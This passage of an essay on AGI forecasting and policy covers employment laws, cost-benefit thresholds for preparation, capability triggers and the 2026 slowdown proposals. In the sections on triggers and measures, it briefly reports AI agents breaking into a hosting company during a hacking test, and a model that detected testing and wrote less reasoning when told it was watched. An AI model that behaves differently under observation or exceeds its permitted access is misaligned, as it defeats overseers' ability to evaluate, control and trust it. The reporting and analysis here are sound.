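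President Biden issued an executive order on AI a few days before the summit. The order covered dangerous capabilities as well as bias, fraud, privacy and the displacement of workers. It is a weaker test than the summit of whether one concern crowds out another, because an order can be lengthened to cover more topics, while a summit has a fixed number of hours.

### Laws on AI and employment

Chueri and Törnberg counted parliamentary speeches and found that those connecting AI with work became much more common while interest in AGI was also growing. This suggests that talk of AGI has not taken over politics. If it had, there should also be few new laws on AI and work.

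American lawmakers have addressed both AI's effects on workers and its catastrophic risks, at least in different states. Laws on both subjects took effect on 1 January 2026. Illinois changed its Human Rights Act to forbid employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in decisions such as hiring and promotion, and to make them tell workers when they use AI for such decisions. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

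But the Illinois law covers whether decisions are fair, not how many jobs there are. A company can stop hiring junior programmers because Claude does their work and still comply with it. Someone who accepts the distraction argument could point to this gap. Lawmakers would probably have started with discrimination anyway, though, because discrimination law has existed for decades and is easy to extend to new software, while there is no agreed remedy for a fall in junior hiring whose cause economists still dispute.

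In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which is meant to address part of the gap by requiring large companies to report to the Department of Labor any layoffs caused by AI. Hawley is also one of the few members of Congress who take AGI seriously in public. His case suggests that a politician can be interested in AGI without losing interest in jobs, though two laws and a bill are a small sample.

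### Can the two concerns help each other?

In 2025 Narayanan publicly admitted that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had already changed his mind more than a year earlier, so Hoes and Gilardi's experiments were not the reason. He considered the effect on individual opinion separately from the effect on groups that lobby governments, and thought the evidence since Biden's order supported neither worry. He also thought that people concerned about catastrophe and people concerned about present harms had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together. His other arguments against treating AGI as a milestone don't depend on the distraction argument.

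Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 TIME article, that dealing with AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. CSER, a Cambridge University research centre that studies existential risk, similarly calls the split between near-term and long-term camps a mistake.

Concerns about AGI timelines and nearer economic effects overlap most clearly in the information collected about AI. Anthropic expects very powerful AI soon, and its records of how people use Claude helped Brynjolfsson and his colleagues study young workers. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel about economic growth as well as AGI. Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs is a claim about employment, and it might have attracted much less notice if he didn't run a company trying to build such AI.

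The concerns still compete for funding, since a foundation can't spend the same money on both research on controlling superintelligence and a retraining scheme. People can also use one concern to dismiss another, as Eric Schmidt did when he treated AGI as a reason to accept more emissions from data centres.

Whether talk of AGI timelines is a distraction depends on how likely AGI is to arrive soon. If AGI is 50 years away, a committee that spends a month on it instead of on junior hiring has probably wasted the month. If there is an even chance of AGI by 2030, the same committee might reasonably regard last year's hiring figures as the distraction. People who disagree about the date have to discuss it before they can settle which topic is the distraction, but critics want less of that discussion.

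### Could AGI come before mass unemployment?

The distraction argument assumes that large effects on employment will come first and AGI later. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, thinks the order could be the reverse. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. New technology regularly destroys jobs, and the people who lose them usually find others. If AI replaced three million American truck drivers, most would eventually do something else.
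2. To leave them unemployed for good, AI would have to beat them at nearly everything else that an employer might pay them for, including work that needs hands, eyes and tact.
3. AI that can do scientific research may need less dexterity and less social skill than that.
4. So AI that speeds up science enormously, and AI research with it, could arrive before AI that makes large numbers of people permanently unemployable.

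If he is right, a government that plans to tackle mass unemployment first and AGI afterwards has them in the wrong order. Events so far fit his argument fairly well. By late 2026, AI seemed to be speeding up research at Anthropic, while total employment at the firms in the ADP payroll records was still rising.

Step 3 is the easiest to question. Much scientific research requires somebody to handle samples in a laboratory, and a robot that could do that might also be able to stack shelves. Karnofsky's argument therefore works best for research done entirely on computers, including much AI research.

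Karnofsky's argument is also only about *lasting, widespread* unemployment. He sets aside temporary losses, which he regards as a normal part of economic life. But three years without a first job can do lasting harm to a 23-year-old even if the national unemployment rate never moves. AI doesn't have to be able to do everything to lower wages, erode skills or cause a shortage of junior posts, and the evidence suggests that at least the shortage has begun. His argument is a good reply to someone who wants to postpone thinking about AGI until robots have taken most of the jobs, but it doesn't address concerns about this year's graduates.

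### When present calm is misleading

Looking only at AI's present effects is also risky. *Nature and the machines*, another reply to Nature's 2023 editorial, calls it a serious failure of judgement because the journal hadn't considered the consequences of being wrong. If Nature persuades people to ignore a danger that turns out to be real, the harm could be far worse than some unnecessary worry. The reply is about extinction, but the same reasoning applies to employment.

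Suppose, for illustration, that AI puts 0.25% of workers out of a job in 2027, and that the figure doubles every year. It would reach 1% in 2029, still hard to distinguish from the ordinary ups and downs of the economy, and 8% in 2032. If a retraining programme takes three years to set up and the government waited for the 1% before starting, the programme would open in 2032. If the government started in 2027, it would open in 2030, when the figure was 2%. But real trends often slow down long before they reach 8%, and in that case the early programme would have spent money on people who didn't need it.

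Acemoglu told Lichtenberg in August 2026 that employment in customer service had barely changed in recent years, although it is one of the jobs people most often expect AI to take. The work may be harder to automate than it looks, or firms may still be working out how to do it. Total employment doesn't show which explanation is right, or who is being hired. In the payroll study, the number of young people in the most exposed jobs was falling even though total employment in those jobs showed no sign of a problem.

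## When should a forecast date change policy?

A forecast date for AGI matters to policy only when a plausible early year and a plausible late year would lead to different choices. Often the choice is the same either way. If a health ministry would hire the same ten AI specialists whether it expected AGI in 2028 or in 2050, it can hire them without settling the date. Forecasts could help with planning a retraining programme that takes three years to set up, because it has to start before anyone can be sure that workers will need it.

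### When is preparation worth its cost?

Suppose a government can prepare for a dangerous jump in AI's abilities before 2029. Preparing costs C whatever happens, and it averts a loss of L if the jump comes. If the chance of a jump is p, preparing averts an average loss of p × L, so it pays when

*p > C ÷ L*

A plan that costs $1 billion and would avert a loss of $10 billion is worth having if the chance of a jump is above 10%. The government only needs to know whether the chance is above or below 10%.

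In the podcast interview *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil gave odds that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, has long expected AI to take much longer. By Patel's summary, Kokotajlo gives the event more than a 50% chance and Erdil about 20%.

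| Cost of averting a $10 billion loss | Chance needed | Erdil (20%) | Kokotajlo (over 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% | Prepare | Prepare |
| $3 billion | 30% | Don't prepare | Prepare |
| $6 billion | 60% | Don't prepare | Depends how far over 50% |

Both should prepare if C ÷ L is below 0.2, and their best choices clearly differ only when it is between 0.2 and 0.5. The two men seem to take a similar view. Patel writes that they agreed the gap between their probabilities was not huge, and that the world needs a sensible plan whichever number is right. He adds that the plan should include less hostility towards China if superintelligence will need a global treaty.

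Erdil gave 10–20% odds of a "software-only singularity" within three years, by late 2029. In that scenario, AI keeps improving AI with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data, until perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Those are not his odds of AGI by a slower route, mass unemployment or a catastrophe. A labour ministry should start instead from his median date for full automation, which is 2040.

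The two also disagree about how well very powerful AI systems would treat people. Someone who expects good treatment will estimate a lower L, and may reject a plan that Kokotajlo favours even while agreeing with him on the date.

#### What the example leaves out

Few plans avert an entire loss. If the $1 billion plan averts only a quarter of the $10 billion loss, the probability needed to justify it rises from 10% to 40%, and Erdil and Kokotajlo no longer agree on whether it is worthwhile.

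Acting too early can also do harm beyond the money spent. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April review for the research organisation RAND, list some of the ways. Premature rules can favour large firms over start-ups, put obstacles in the way of open-source software, and discourage research that nobody will ever know was missing. If preparing for a jump that doesn't come does a further $2 billion of harm, the same $1 billion plan needs a 25% chance. (The formula becomes (C + H) ÷ (L + H), where H is the extra harm.)

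Sarma and colleagues also warn that a big enough disaster can justify almost any precaution. If the loss L is $100 trillion, a one in 100,000 chance of it justifies spending $1 billion. The estimate of L therefore needs as much scrutiny as the forecast date, though it usually gets less.

### Which measures depend on the date?

Sarma and colleagues separate investments that are useful in any scenario from policies that make sense only on a particular timeline. The table applies this distinction to some measures governments could take now.

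| Measure | If AGI comes before 2029 | If AGI comes around 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Better statistics on hiring and layoffs | Show the disruption as it begins | Show slower changes, including today's |
| Reporting of AI incidents | Useful | Useful |
| Outside evaluation of new models | Useful | Useful |
| A pause in frontier training in 2027 | May buy time for safety work | Delays benefits and may gain little |
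| Waiting for job losses before planning for them | Too late | Reasonable |
| Redesigning schools | Too late for most pupils | Could help a whole generation |
| Pension reform | Too late to phase in | Time to phase it in |

The first three measures are cheap and would be worth having even if AGI never came. Economists disagree about why firms are hiring fewer young people, and better statistics would help them now. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Other companies needed to know about the break-in, whatever they thought about AGI. METR's assessment of Anthropic took only a few people's work, which costs very little compared with what a frontier company spends on computing power.

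The case for a pause depends much more on the date. If the next generation of models could take over AI research, a pause in 2027 might be the last chance to make them safe. If AGI is decades away and needs a method that nobody has invented, a pause in 2027 would hold back useful products, and safety researchers would spend the pause studying the wrong kind of system.

Schools and pensions change so slowly that it hardly matters to their planning whether AGI is forecast for 2027 or 2030. A child who starts school at five in 2026 will turn 25 in 2046. Her teachers need a forecast of how people will work in the 2040s, which depends on how widely AI is adopted as well as on what is invented. They should be wary of cutting her education because AGI might make it pointless, since she couldn't easily get those years back if the forecast was wrong.

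Pensions have a similar lead time, because people need decades to adjust their savings when a government changes the rules. Economists' forecasts in the survey by Karger and colleagues imply that by 2050 there would be about 7% fewer workers under rapid AI progress than under slow progress, and so fewer people paying into pension schemes funded from wages. A government could start now to make pensions less dependent on wages, without deciding which forecast is right.

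Unemployment insurance and retraining fall in between. Sarma and colleagues think such help can wait until job losses or falling wages show up in the data. But they point out that passing the laws, finding the money and building the administration takes years, and that very fast automation might leave no comparable jobs to retrain for. A government can partly solve this problem by building the system early and paying out only once those losses appear.

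### Acting on a capability instead of a year

Governments and companies can avoid relying on a forecast year by writing rules that take effect when AI can do a particular thing. For example, a rule might require tighter security for any model that can help someone design a dangerous virus, whether the first such model appears in 2027 or 2040. Sarma and colleagues favour this approach for safety and security because such a model is a danger as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it yet. Evaluators therefore need access to models before release.

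People can use the same approach to decide when to revise a forecast. Sarma and colleagues suggest that anyone planning on a late date should reconsider if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

Waiting for a trigger can be better than preparing now or doing nothing. One example is the $3 billion plan on which Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed. Suppose a test can warn of a jump early enough to carry out the whole plan, but gives a false alarm in 10% of cases where no jump is coming. The table gives the average gain in billions of dollars, with Kokotajlo's chance taken as 50%.

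| | Prepare now | Wait for a test that catches 80% of jumps | Wait for a test that catches 50% of jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil (20%) | −1.00 | +0.88 | +0.46 |
| Kokotajlo (50%) | +2.00 | +2.65 | +1.60 |

For Erdil, the better test has a 16% chance of saving $7 billion (the $10 billion loss minus the plan's $3 billion cost) and an 8% chance of wasting $3 billion, for an average gain of $0.88 billion. With that test, both men should wait for the alarm, so they don't need to agree on the date. With the worse test, Kokotajlo should prepare at once, because half of the jumps would come without warning.

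#### When the measurement fails

It can be hard to tell whether a threshold for action has been crossed. One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI improves. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares what Anthropic's documents said about this threshold while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. An amended prospectus said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" it. On 9 November, the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's newest released model, said that the model had not met it, though the assessment was uncertain. On 10 November, a second amendment to the prospectus said that Anthropic had met it, based on the company's overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models".

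Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Some outsiders thought the moment had already come. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration."

The available measurements could not show whether the threshold of 2 had been reached, because it lies well inside the error range of METR's estimate. The share of the speed-up that came from AI was even less certain. Anthropic decided by looking ahead, which turned a capability trigger back into a forecast. That is sensible if people need time to respond, but it brings back the kind of disagreement that triggers are supposed to avoid.

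Tests can also miss a danger because a model behaves differently when watched. Rodriguez writes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that safety testers found GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

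A benchmark that overstates AI's abilities causes the opposite problem, a false alarm. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons measured on tidy test tasks greatly overstate what AI can do in messy real work. He cites OpenAI's internal data from June to October 2026, in which the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. A government that acted when AI reached a month-long time horizon on a benchmark might therefore act years too soon.

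Even a correct alarm is useless if nobody responds. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI has already passed professional exams and reached near-top scores on tests meant to last for years, and that no single milestone changed policy much. They advise against "trip wires" that trigger a response automatically, since people can't foresee what the right response will be. They would instead use the indicators to guide regular reassessment.

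That caution makes sense for responses such as halting all training, where a false alarm would do a lot of damage. It is less convincing where a false alarm would do little harm. If a law made a company admit outside evaluators once its models passed a certain score, a faulty benchmark would waste a few people's time. A reassessment that commits nobody to anything is also easy to postpone.

### The 2026 proposals to slow down

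Forecasts were only part of what started the 2026 argument over slowing AI development. After AI agents had carried out several high-profile hacks, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up (quoted in Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*).

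The news agency ANI reported that the essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators are useful on almost any timeline, so a company gives up little by admitting them even if AGI is distant. Coordinating a slowdown is much harder, because a company that slows down alone can lose customers, investors and researchers to rivals.

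Support also came from more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, who signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Shapira's *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*.

In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project's forecasters wrote that if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier development, as quoted by Mowshowitz. They would like an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

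According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano, who also wants a pause, puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if companies press ahead as fast as they can. But he also sees a danger in delay, because if a company with weak security holds back a very powerful model, someone may steal the model or the methods behind it.

Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, though he agrees that the world needs a plan. These views are consistent because planning requires far less sacrifice than pausing. A 20% chance of an intelligence explosion can easily justify a plan without justifying a pause.

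The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", but thinks the plan is plausible enough to aim for.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government showed much enthusiasm for slowing down. The Indian Express reported that President Trump and Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed with Amodei's call, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported it. China rejected it, according to a Rest of World headline that Shapira lists in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls,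 an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. These measures could catch a dangerous model, but they wouldn't by themselves slow AI development.

### A slowdown changes the date

*AI 2040* gives two dates for superintelligence, 2030 and 2040, which differ because they assume different policies. Any AGI forecast depends on what governments and companies will do, so forecasters should state what they assume about it. The AI Futures Project's November forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027 assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Christiano's estimate of a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year also assumes that nobody slows down.

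Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown at 30%. Her overall forecast is 38% (0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%). She could truthfully publish 50%, 10% or 38%, and a reader who compared her 50% with someone else's 38% might wrongly conclude that the two forecasters disagree about technology.

Some of the gaps between published forecasts may come from different assumptions about whether research will be interrupted. Researchers answering the AI Impacts survey are told to assume that nothing seriously disrupts scientific work, which would seem to rule out a long pause. Forecasters answering a Metaculus question that just asks when AGI will arrive have to allow for a pause themselves.

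An assumption about policy also makes a forecast harder to grade. If governments halt frontier training in early 2027 and no superhuman researcher appears that year, the AI Futures Project's forecast hasn't failed, because its condition wasn't met. A forecaster could abuse this by blaming any miss on a slowdown. OpenAI held up its largest training run for a few weeks in the summer of 2026, and some people might call that a substantial slowdown. Forecasters should therefore say in advance how long a pause must last, and how many companies must join it, before their forecast no longer applies.

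A forecast can also change when AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues point out that an early date can speed up development by attracting money and talent, while a late one may do the opposite. They compare this with Moore's law, which began as an observation about chips and became a schedule that firms tried to keep to. Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because everyone in the industry knew that a firm that didn't keep pace would fall behind. An early AGI date might similarly push AI companies to meet it, or it might frighten governments into imposing a pause.

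This also changes the calculation at the start of the section, which treats the chance of a jump as fixed, even though a slowdown is meant to lower it. If a slowdown cuts the chance of a $10 billion loss from 50% to 10%, it averts $4 billion on average. If it cuts the chance from 20% to 5%, it averts $1.5 billion. These figures overstate the benefit if the slowdown merely moves the loss from 2028 to 2031. The extra years are valuable mainly if researchers use them to make the jump safer.

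### Planning for more than one date

Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI forecasts the way defence planners treat a possible war over Taiwan. The planners prepare without first agreeing on how likely the war is, because it is plausible and would be very serious. A government could write one plan for AGI in 2028, another for 2040 and a third in case present methods stall. It should start with the measures that appear in all three and decide what evidence would make it switch between plans.

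The review also recommends that forecasters ask more useful questions. A minister who is told that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a new law would change that chance. She would learn more from two forecasts, one assuming the law passes and one assuming it doesn't. If the most important changes might come in the late 2020s, she also needs updates more than once a year.

This advice is sensible, but the review is not a reliable guide to the forecasts. Language models did most of the drafting, and although human researchers directed, checked and revised the text, it contains at least two mistakes. It says that the AI Impacts date for full automation requires economic deployment, but the survey told respondents to ignore adoption. It also repeats Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts' predictions about AI are no different from anyone else's, which was based on a misread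 spreadsheet.

Sarma and colleagues acknowledge a more basic difficulty, which is that many of the institutions they want to build would not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right. They conclude that governments should begin immediately, starting with the quickest measures. An agency could bring in outside evaluators within months, for example, while a new benefits system might take several years.

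Mowshowitz suggests that any such plan is bad if it needs more time than AI developments in 2027 might leave, or if it depends on everything happening in 2027 and has no fallback. A safety institute that planned to publish its first evaluation in 2030 could be too late, and one that spent its whole budget in 2027 would have no money left if AI took longer.
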